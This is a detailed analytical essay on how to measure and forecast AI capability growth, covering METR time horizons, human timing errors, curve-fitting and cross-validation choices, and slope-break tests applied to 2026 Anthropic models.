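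Forecasters who care about useful work often prefer the 80% horizon, since an assistant that fails half the time needs constant checking. The AI 2027 trendline uses it too. But METR does not measure the 80% horizon separately. It comes from a fitted success curve with only two parameters, as Thomas Kwa explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026). If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even though it got no worse at anything.

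Failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model's occasional mistakes on trivial tasks had made the curve shallower, so it stayed above 50% for longer.

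METR's estimates of the 80% horizon may be too low or too high. Barry fitted several other reasonable curves, which raised the estimates for recent models by up to 100%. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR overstates the horizon about tenfold because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. The growth rate is less disputed, as METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would need many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to broken tasks.

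Another approach compares a model's success rate with people's instead of a fixed threshold, since METR's human testers also fail more often as tasks get longer. A model's human-relative horizon is the length of the longest task on which it is at least as reliable as the testers. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, calculated this as the task length at which their success curves cross. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours but remained more reliable than the human testers up to 4.5 hours.

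This measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. For the same models and tasks, the post's statistical comparison strongly favoured a hyperbolic curve for the human-relative horizon but slightly favoured an exponential for the 50% horizon. The post cautions that the result was sensitive to which models were included in the fit.

The crossing point is very sensitive to the steepness of the curves. If β is the model's steepness per doubling of task length and h its 50% horizon, and b and k are the same quantities for people, the curves cross at

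log₂ t = (β log₂ h − b log₂ k) / (β − b)

As β approaches b, the denominator approaches zero. The next table uses invented numbers, with a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a steepness of 0.4 for people.

| Model's steepness | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60 minutes | 5 hours | 56 hours |
| 0.50 | 44 minutes | 5 hours | 617 hours |
| 0.45 | 35 minutes | 5 hours | 76,000 hours |
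| 0.40 | 27 minutes | 5 hours | infinite |

From top to bottom, the model becomes less reliable on short tasks while its human-relative horizon goes to infinity. Something like this happened with Claude Opus 4.5, whose curve was about as shallow as the human one. The resulting estimate, about 840,000 years, is in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*.

The human success rates that AI has to beat are also low. The curve for METR's testers predicts 22% success on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on month-long ones, and METR gives these rates little weight because the testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. Using the measured human curve, the forum post projected that AI would surpass people at every task length in September 2026. Assuming instead that people succeed at 80% of 16-hour tasks moved the date to April 2027. Comparing AI with human success rates is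 a sound idea, since a fixed 50% or 80% target has no particular connection to human performance. But until someone collects better human data, the measure is too unstable to show whether progress is superexponential.

### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

METR has to infer a model's time horizon from tasks of about that length, and its suite has few long tasks. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. None took more than 30 hours. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR can learn little about the task length at which the model's success rate would fall below half.

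Claude Opus 4.6 reached this point in February 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 tasks with estimated times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the upper limit was more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. A commenter under *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the interval for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, already ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The two intervals overlap widely.

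These intervals reflect which tasks happen to be in the suite. METR repeatedly draws new samples from its task families, tasks and runs, and refits the curve each time. Barry considers the selection of tasks the largest source of error, but also recalculated the Opus 4.6 figure under other reasonable choices:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 hours 59 minutes |
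| Other success curves | Down to about 8 hours |
| Adjusting for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The last figure is at the very bottom of METR's interval. The estimate drops on private tasks mostly because they exclude a handful of public machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thought the high scores looked legitimate. Even so, a few tasks moved the estimate by almost five hours.

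Most of these changes lower the newest models' horizons and have less effect on older ones. Noise in the human times, for example, made little difference to 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5. Correcting for it would lower the end of the curve, where superexponential growth would first become visible. A bend that depends on one or two models near the limit of the suite is therefore poor evidence of it.

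When METR added its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it had at the time. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America, but Kinniment and colleagues still say the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally either, but still revised the forecast sharply. In January, Cotra had forecast a 24-hour horizon, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. After seeing Opus 4.6 solve most of the long tasks, Cotra found it implausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later, and raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's working-week horizon in November is near the top of the January range and well short of 100 hours, though METR had changed its tasks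 in the meantime. The results from the saturated suite were therefore useful for judging whether the forecast should rise, but much less useful for estimating by how much.

Cotra also doubts that horizons of many weeks mean the same thing as shorter ones. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a year-long one may be little more than a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. A colleague at METR suggested measuring such projects by how long they would take a large team rather than one person.

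### Errors in the human times

Errors in the times METR assigns to its tasks also affect every horizon. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate instead. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The times for the tasks that appear longest are especially likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest.

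Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human data is too weak to support any conclusion. Witkin calculates that METR's original suite had only about three successful timings per task. METR recruited many of the testers through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour. It gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most testers still made more money by working slowly. METR's published intervals treat the human times as exact, so they leave out the resulting uncertainty.

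The usual defence is that such errors don't affect the growth rate. If every task really takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform. A specialist might finish a long task much faster than METR's testers did but save little time on a short one. If that shrank the range of task lengths from five doublings to four, a measured doubling time of four months would really be five.

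*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested much of this in late November by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were far less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. That increase runs opposite to Barry's correction for noise, so it isn't clear whether METR's horizons are too long or too short overall.

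The reanalysis answers most, but not all, of the objection to METR's average growth rate. If stronger testers tended to take the harder tasks, METR would underestimate the length of long tasks relative to easy ones, and true growth would be faster than its chart shows, the opposite of what Witkin expects. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. A stable average is also weak evidence of whether the doubling time is shrinking, which depends much more on the newest models, whose estimates are the least certain.

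At the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November chart, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon equals a little over four months of progress. That is tolerable in a forecast for the 2030s, but large when judging whether a model is a few months ahead of a trendline.

### A checklist for choosing a measure

1. Start from the event to forecast. Time horizons suit questions about long software tasks, the ECI suits comparisons across many skills, and revenue or employment suits questions about economic effects.
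2. Keep to one success rate and one task suite. The 50% horizon is the safer choice for growth rates, and horizons from a company's internal work don't belong on the same line as METR's.
3. Count the tasks longer than the model's horizon. If there are only a few, or the model solves most of them, read the estimate as a rough range.
4. Find out whether people completed the longest tasks under timed conditions or an expert estimated their length.
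5. Plot AI difficulty against human time, and look for flat or steep stretches where the trend appears to change.
6. Redraw the trend using total scores and the ECI. If it bends on only one of the three, suspect the axis first.
7. Before counting two measures as independent support, check whether they share benchmarks or changed their mix of tasks at the same time.
8. Remove the newest one or two models and fit the trend again. A superexponential that disappears without them needs more data.

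## Fitting curves to the record and comparing them

Two forecasters who agree on a measure can still disagree about whether AI is accelerating, because they must also choose which models to include, when the record starts, what scale to fit on, which curves to compare and how to pick the best one. Any of these choices can create or hide a bend in the trend, so it is safest to make them before seeing the results.

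### Preparing the data

Most trend lines use only frontier models, which can exclude even a major lab's new release. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in February 2026. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) recorded METR's first estimates as 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2 already stood at 6.6 hours, so a frontier chart includes Opus 4.6 and leaves out GPT-5.3-Codex. This is appropriate for tracking the best AI available, but it favours models whose scores are too high by chance. Those models are more likely to set a record, and an equally good model released a month later then fails to set one.

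Using every major release avoids this selection but includes models that their developers never meant to be the strongest. Recording the best score available on each day gives every month the same weight, whereas a list of releases gives more weight to periods with more releases.

The start date matters even more. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, 172 days when they started in 2023 and left out the shortest tasks, and about three months when they used only models from 2024 onward. Fitting a long record averages over changes of pace, but one or two models can determine the result for a short one. METR had only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025, and had little confidence in that trend. Picking the start date after seeing where the chart bends also adds an uncounted parameter to the fit.

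The fit also depends on the scale used for the horizon. Least squares, the usual fitting method, minimises the sum of the squared errors. If the errors are in minutes, the newest models largely determine the fit. Missing a three-hour horizon by 10% adds 324 to the sum, while overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of 100 adds about 11. On a logarithmic scale, a given percentage error counts the same for every model, which is why METR and Epoch AI fit the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line through log horizons means the horizon grows exponentially, and an "exponential" fitted to log horizons means it grows double-exponentially.

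### Testing a curve on later models

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better. A straight line is a quadratic with no curvature, so the best quadratic can never fit worse than the best line. With enough parameters, a curve can pass through every data point, but it then fits the measurement errors too and extends them into the future.

As a small example, suppose a forecaster in August 2025 had fitted a straight line and a quadratic to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of the six reasoning models that had set records by then, from o1-mini to GPT-5, and used each curve to predict the scores of the four record-setting models of the next six months. The table uses the scores that Epoch AI listed in September 2026, and "typical error" means the root mean square error, in index points.

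| | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the six models in the fit | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Typical error on the next four models | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Prediction for GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 156.2 | 157.3 | 152.3 |

The quadratic fitted the earlier data slightly better but predicted later results much worse. A large early gain, from o1-mini to o1, made progress appear to be slowing, so the curve implied that AI capability would peak in April 2026 and then decline. With different chance variation in the early data, the quadratic would have curved upward and predicted explosive growth.

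One remedy is a score that penalizes each extra parameter, such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC) or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). These scores are useful for comparing curves on a small dataset, but they are calculated from the same data used to fit the curves. A more direct test is to fit the curve to only the earlier data and measure how far its predictions are from the later data.

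METR's success curves show the same effect. METR normally estimates a separate steepness for each AI. Barry tested this by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A version with a single steepness for all AIs had the smallest error, although it is less flexible. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison and found that the simpler version was more accurate on 11 of 12 measures, because the extra parameters had mostly captured noise.

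### METR's comparison in 2025

In METR's first comparison of trend curves, Kwa and colleagues tested how well a straight line, a hyperbola and an exponential fitted the horizons of 12 frontier models released since 2019. The exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation in log horizons (R² ≥ 0.96), and the other two fitted poorly.

METR deliberately did not fit a double exponential, because that curve can imitate an exponential as closely as needed and so would almost always fit at least as well. With only 12 models, and a two-parameter curve already fitting them so well, METR expected any more flexible curve to overfit.

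That was a sensible reason to forecast with an exponential, but the high R² is little evidence that the trend was straight. Suppose horizons grow at a constant rate for four years and then twice as fast for two, and are measured without error every six months. A single straight line through the log horizons still has an R² of 0.97, because the bend is small compared with the total rise. METR did see signs of a bend. OpenAI's o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and METR recommended a formal test for a change of slope if the faster growth continued.

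### How a new task suite changed the trend

In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite, and the trend became faster without any new models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times from both suites:

| Models released since | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of its 33 models. It could not easily rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the new suite's trend since 2019 combines their old horizons with new ones for later models. This combined trend has the same average pace as before but is slightly less straight.

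The new suite gives a steeper recent trend because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 two years later, the horizon rose from 8.5 to 289 minutes on the old suite, doubling every 147 days. On the new suite, it rose from 3.6 to 320 minutes, doubling every 116 days.

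METR thinks the new suite has a slightly different mix of task difficulty and is better overall. The new suite also narrowed the error bars, with the upper limit for Opus 4.5 falling from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human timings for only 5 of the new suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the old suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range over which frontier horizons rose during 2025.

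A correction in March 2026 had the opposite effect. METR's fitting procedure had penalized steepness, which made every success curve slightly too shallow and overstated the 50% horizon for the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

These revisions are too small to cast doubt on the steep rise in horizons since 2019, but they are large compared with the difference between an exponential and a mild superexponential. *AGI Progress Journal* declared an "accelerating exponential" the best fit on 20 February, the day METR published the 14.5-hour figure. Within two weeks, the newest point in that fit had dropped by a sixth.

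### Epoch AI's study of April 2026

The most thorough comparison to date is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which judged eight curves by how well they predicted later data. It used four measures, since a bend in only one might come from the way that measure was built:

- The ECI, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that takes the record back to March 2022.
- METR's 50% horizon from the new task suite, as a logarithm.
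- A mathematics index built from several sets of problems, from school competitions to the research-level FrontierMath.
- An index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Epoch AI used much the same method for the last two as for the ECI, and it put the mathematics index on the ECI's scale.

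The study used four versions of each dataset: frontier models only; all main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best score on each day; and a daily score that rises smoothly from one record to the next. The last version matters because a rush of releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same for all four.

The table lists the candidate curves from slowest to fastest implied growth. Here, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are constants.

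| Curve | Score at time t | Meaning for time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Exponential |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Two exponentials, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a corner | Exponential, or a break in trend |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slightly superexponential |
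| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Superexponential |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Superexponential |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Double exponential |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI compared the curves with expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates a forecaster who updates after every release. The procedure fits each curve to the data up to a given point, measures its error on later models, then adds the next observation and repeats until the data run out. For METR's horizons, the first window ended in January 2024. Epoch AI measured errors on the next observation and on all observations within the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main test in advance, because a shorter period barely tests a forecast and a longer one would leave too few windows.

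A single model could determine which curve has the lowest average error. To check for this, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, or one block of 10% of the days in the daily datasets, and ranked the curves again after each removal. It counted any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best-performing curves. Epoch AI describes this as a rough guide to which curves are close to the best, not a formal statistical test.

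On three of the four measures, a single straight line from 2023 onward fit clearly worse than curves that allowed for a speedup. The reasoning split fit best across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The jump is visible in the ECI. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, four points above Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which set the record for non-reasoning models that month. Epoch AI's September 2026 update puts the rate of progress at 14 points a year for the reasoning frontier and 6 for non-reasoning models, so four points is about eight months of progress at the older, slower rate. A smooth superexponential fit includes such a jump in a continuing acceleration, and so predicts further acceleration even if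 the jump happened only once.

Several superlinear curves fit nearly as well on any one measure, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate. It established that progress on these measures had sped up compared with the trend before reasoning models, but not that progress kept speeding up afterwards. The test could not clearly distinguish a pair of straight lines, which describes one change of pace followed by steady growth, from the quadratic and the curves below it in the table, which describe growth that gets faster every year.

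WeirdML was the exception, where a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained their models for such a restricted setting, so the methods behind the speedup elsewhere helped less. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which may be too little to reveal a change. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works especially well. Progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

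The reasoning label also covers several developments that happened together. Over the same few months, companies began using more computing power to run their models, scaled up reinforcement learning, and released models that write out long chains of reasoning. The study dates the change to that period but can't establish which of these developments caused it. Epoch AI's record of frontier non-reasoning models also ends in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, so nobody can check how quickly their trend would have risen since.

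Cross-validation keeps future data from being used to fit a curve's constants, but it doesn't stop an analyst from using hindsight to choose which curves to compare. The first ECI window ended in June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models, so a forecaster at that point would have had no reason to plan for a second line. The test windows also overlap, and most of them cover the same event. The study is therefore strong evidence about what happened in 2024 and 2025, but much weaker evidence that a split of this kind will predict the next change.

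None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, although the piecewise line could have turned downward. The list also omits the AI Futures Project's preferred superexponential, the shrinking-doubling curve, in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. Like that curve, the hyperbola reaches infinity on a definite date, but it rises much more abruptly near that date because Epoch AI fitted it to log horizons.

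### Curves that the horizon data can't separate

Jonas Moss reached a similar impasse with a different method. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks, the ability of each AI and the trend in ability in a single statistical model. Four shapes for the trend fitted the new suite's results about equally well, but their forecasts were years apart:

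| Trend in ability | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line corresponds to exponential growth, with a doubling time of 4.3 months. The power law could have bent up or down, and under that model the data ruled out a downward bend. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimated date stayed where Moss's starting assumptions had put it, so the data contained almost no information about it.

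This comparison was a less demanding test than Epoch AI's because Moss's score leaves out one result at a time, so a curve can use both earlier and later models to predict the missing one. A researcher at METR replied that the data go back to 2019, and that over the full period a straight line or a slightly superlinear power law would probably fit best. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still scored about the same, but the longer record had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss did not try the obvious candidate, two straight lines joined at the kink.

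The trend also depends on the success rate used to measure the horizon. A commenter under the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* saw a different pattern in the 80% horizons: little progress after GPT-4, a steep rise as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. Another noted that Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon had caused much excitement, lay roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80%. A lasting superexponential trend should eventually bend both series upward, but in early 2026 only the noisier end of the 50% series suggested one.

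Forecasts therefore depend mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs. METR made the same point about the AI Futures Project's timelines model in January 2026. Moss's table suggests reporting the forecasts of several well-fitting curves side by side, because the interval around one curve does not account for the chance that another is right. For the 125-year horizon, the straight line's 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033, which excludes the central dates for both the power law and the quadratic.

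### The S-curve and the models that followed

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that the trend bends the opposite way and levels off. They fitted a single logistic curve directly to the time horizons, in minutes, of 15 frontier models that METR had measured. The curve has a ceiling of about four hours, and its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the sigmoid in two ways. The sigmoid has three parameters and the exponential has two, which gives the sigmoid an advantage because both curves were scored on the same AI models they were fitted to. METR also fitted its exponential to log horizons, which gave GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5, while Ge and colleagues scored both curves in minutes, so the newest models almost entirely determined the result. They acknowledged both problems and said they had to test on past data because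 there were so few models.

A toy experiment in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) shows that such a comparison can mislead. Over 500 rounds of a simulated discovery process, a curve that levels off fitted better than a plain power law, even after AIC's penalty for extra parameters. But when the researchers fitted both curves to the first 100 rounds and predicted the remaining 400, the power law predicted them better in all five runs. The early rounds showed no levelling off, so the researchers had no data from which to estimate the more complex curve's ceiling.

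METR objects to logistic fits for the same reason. Well before its midpoint c, a logistic curve with ceiling K and growth rate r, K / (1 + e^(−r(t − c))), is almost equal to K · e^(−rc) · e^(rt). Data from that period determine r and the product K · e^(−rc), but not K by itself. If horizons double every four months, a ceiling ten times as high with a midpoint 13 months later produces nearly the same early curve. Small errors in the newest horizons can therefore change the estimated ceiling greatly.

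The ceiling can be measured only once growth has visibly slowed, and growth seemed to have slowed in the data that Ge and colleagues used. The doubling time for horizons was about 105 days between o1 and o3, and 247 days between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in their dataset. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR put its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same task suite. With Opus 4.5 as the endpoint instead, the doubling time since o3 is 137 days and most of the slowdown disappears.

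METR had published that estimate in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. The estimate was above the sigmoid's ceiling, although its 95% interval extended below two hours. METR published an estimate of 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2 on 4 February and one for Opus 4.6 on 20 February. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, shows the next model after the analysis far above the projected curve.

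The change of task suite makes the sigmoid's miss look somewhat larger than it was. The sigmoid was fitted to results from the old suite, while the 2026 estimates come from the new one, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same amount gives about six hours, which is half the corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 but still inside that estimate's wide 95% interval. Later models removed the remaining doubt that the ceiling was too low, since GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is several times higher than Opus 4.6's.

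The two-sigmoid version of Ge and colleagues' model put the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. It is harder to dismiss because it allowed fast growth in early 2026. It also had a smaller error than the versions that used exponentials or flexible splines for the two abilities, though this was again error on past data. It implied that growth would slow after mid-2026 without a new breakthrough, but METR's November 2026 chart still showed a doubling time of 3.6 months.

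The theory behind this version doesn't match the measured doubling times. Ge and colleagues proved that the product of several evenly spaced sigmoids rises exponentially before the first inflection point, while all of them are growing, and then grows more slowly each time one levels off. Doubling times should therefore get longer in steps, but the measured ones got shorter when reasoning models arrived. The fitted version can avoid this by letting reasoning ability rise more steeply than base ability, but then the speedup comes from that choice and not from the theorem.

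*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, the paper's version for the machine learning conference ICML, adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Using Epoch AI's expanding windows and adding a saturating curve to the candidate curves would be a good start.

Growth could still level off at some higher point. To estimate when, Alexander's post suggests assuming that a trend is about halfway through its life if nobody understands what drives it. If the current era of AI scaling began in 2019, this rule gives it a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two. The post compares forecasts of an imminent plateau to official solar power projections, which year after year showed installations about to level off. But the rule depends on when the trend began. The faster growth that started with reasoning models was only about a year and a half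 old in early 2026, so the rule gives it an even chance of ending within another year and a half.

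## Testing whether progress sped up in 2026

Studies of the longer record agree that progress sped up around 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models. A second speedup, in late 2025 or 2026, is harder to establish because few models have come out since then and the newest are the hardest to measure. Even a clear second speedup would be evidence of superexponential growth only if the pace were still rising.

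### Comparing slopes before and after a date

The usual test fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. On a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a ratio of two means models gained points twice as fast after that date.

Anthropic applies this test to its own version of the index, the AECI. According to the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and combines this data with Epoch AI's public data. Few results link the internal and public scores, so a model's AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable.

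If the two lines have to meet at the break, the fitted curve is

y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − d)

Here y is the score, t is time in years, d is the date of the break, b is the old slope and c is the change in slope. The ratio is (b + c) / b. With only one model after the break, the second line can pass exactly through that model, whatever the error in its score. If the model is Δ points above the old line and came out g years after the break, the ratio is about

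1 + Δ / (b · g)

A short gap between the break and the new model therefore magnifies errors in the model's score. Suppose the index had been rising by 15 points a year and the new model's score is 3 points too high. That error adds 1.2 to the ratio of the new slope to the old one if the gap is two months, but only 0.2 if it is a year. A slow stretch before the break also raises the ratio, because it lowers the old slope, which is the denominator.

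Analysts can check for both problems by trying a range of break dates, leaving out one model at a time, and adding or removing other developers' models. They can also run the test at dates when nobody suspects a change, to see how large a ratio chance alone can produce. Reporting only the date with the largest ratio exaggerates the change.

### A jump, a new rate or continuing acceleration

A ratio above one could have three explanations. Progress may have jumped once and then continued at the old rate, as it might after an unusually large training run. It may have switched to a faster constant rate. Or it may still be speeding up, as it would if each generation of AI helped build the next one faster.

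The table uses invented numbers to show how these histories diverge. Before the break, the index rises by 15 points a year. In all three cases, a model released six months after the break scores 5 points above the old line. The slope ratio is calculated using a line drawn from the break to the newest model.

| Months after the break | One-off jump | New constant rate | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
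| 6 | 5 points above, ratio 1.7 | 5 points above, ratio 1.7 | 5 points above, ratio 1.7 |
| 12 | 5 points above, ratio 1.3 | 10 points above, ratio 1.7 | 20 points above, ratio 2.3 |
| 18 | 5 points above, ratio 1.2 | 15 points above, ratio 1.7 | 45 points above, ratio 3.0 |

We can't distinguish the histories from the first model alone. As more models arrive, the ratio falls toward one if progress jumped once, holds steady if progress moved to a new constant rate, and climbs if progress is still accelerating. Real data can also combine these histories, for instance a jump followed by a modestly faster rate.

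### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

Anthropic ran the slope test in April 2026 for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the technical report released with the model. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Moving the break ten weeks later, to Claude Opus 4.6, more than doubled the ratio to 4.28, with the slope rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

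The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, includes a trend line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The next table applies the formula for a single new model to this result.

| Date of the break | Time until Mythos Preview | New slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
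| Release of Opus 4.6 | 61 days | 48 points a year | 3.6 |
| Release of Opus 4.5 | 134 days | 29 points a year | 2.2 |
| One year before Mythos Preview | 365 days | 19 points a year | 1.4 |

Anthropic's own ratios differ somewhat because it fitted the lines to all the scores and started from a steeper old slope. But they follow the same pattern, and the choice of date affects them more than anything in the data does. A more stable description is that Mythos Preview arrived about five months early, since gaining 5.8 points took about that long at the old rate.

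Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the same line, which is within the error of the historical trend. If Anthropic's whole range of models had been improving at 29 points a year since Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 should have been about 6 points above the line. This is evidence for a jump specific to Mythos Preview. The slope test didn't include Opus 4.7, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so never counted as a frontier model. The two models also came out too close together for Opus 4.7's score to show whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research.

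That spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for the score. It might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index. The model's price, about five times higher, suggested that Anthropic might have trained it with far more computing power than usual. AI might also have learned general skills that help with long tasks of every kind, or made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, catching up and a large training run.

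Two findings support that judgment. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credited the advance to human research done without much help from AI, although it withheld the details. The productivity gains also looked too small. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Todd cited Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who estimated that the true gain was nearer 1.6 times. Because research also needs computing power, Todd calculated that such a gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

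Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because most benchmarks in the AECI were easier than its level, which widened the error. Todd also reported that outside analysts had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and found Mythos Preview roughly on the trend for all developers. These analysts used the same underlying results as Anthropic, so the conversion isn't independent evidence, but it shows that whether a model looks above trend depends heavily on which models it is compared with. Todd proposed a better test in advance, which was to check whether the next one or two major releases were also above trend.

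### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR provided much of the missing evidence by examining models that Anthropic had not released. Its team, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) lists benchmark results, records of training compute and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews among METR's evidence. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

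Outsiders can check only part of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The AECI scores are therefore the main public support for METR's conclusions, though METR reached them mainly for other reasons.

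In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit about equally well.

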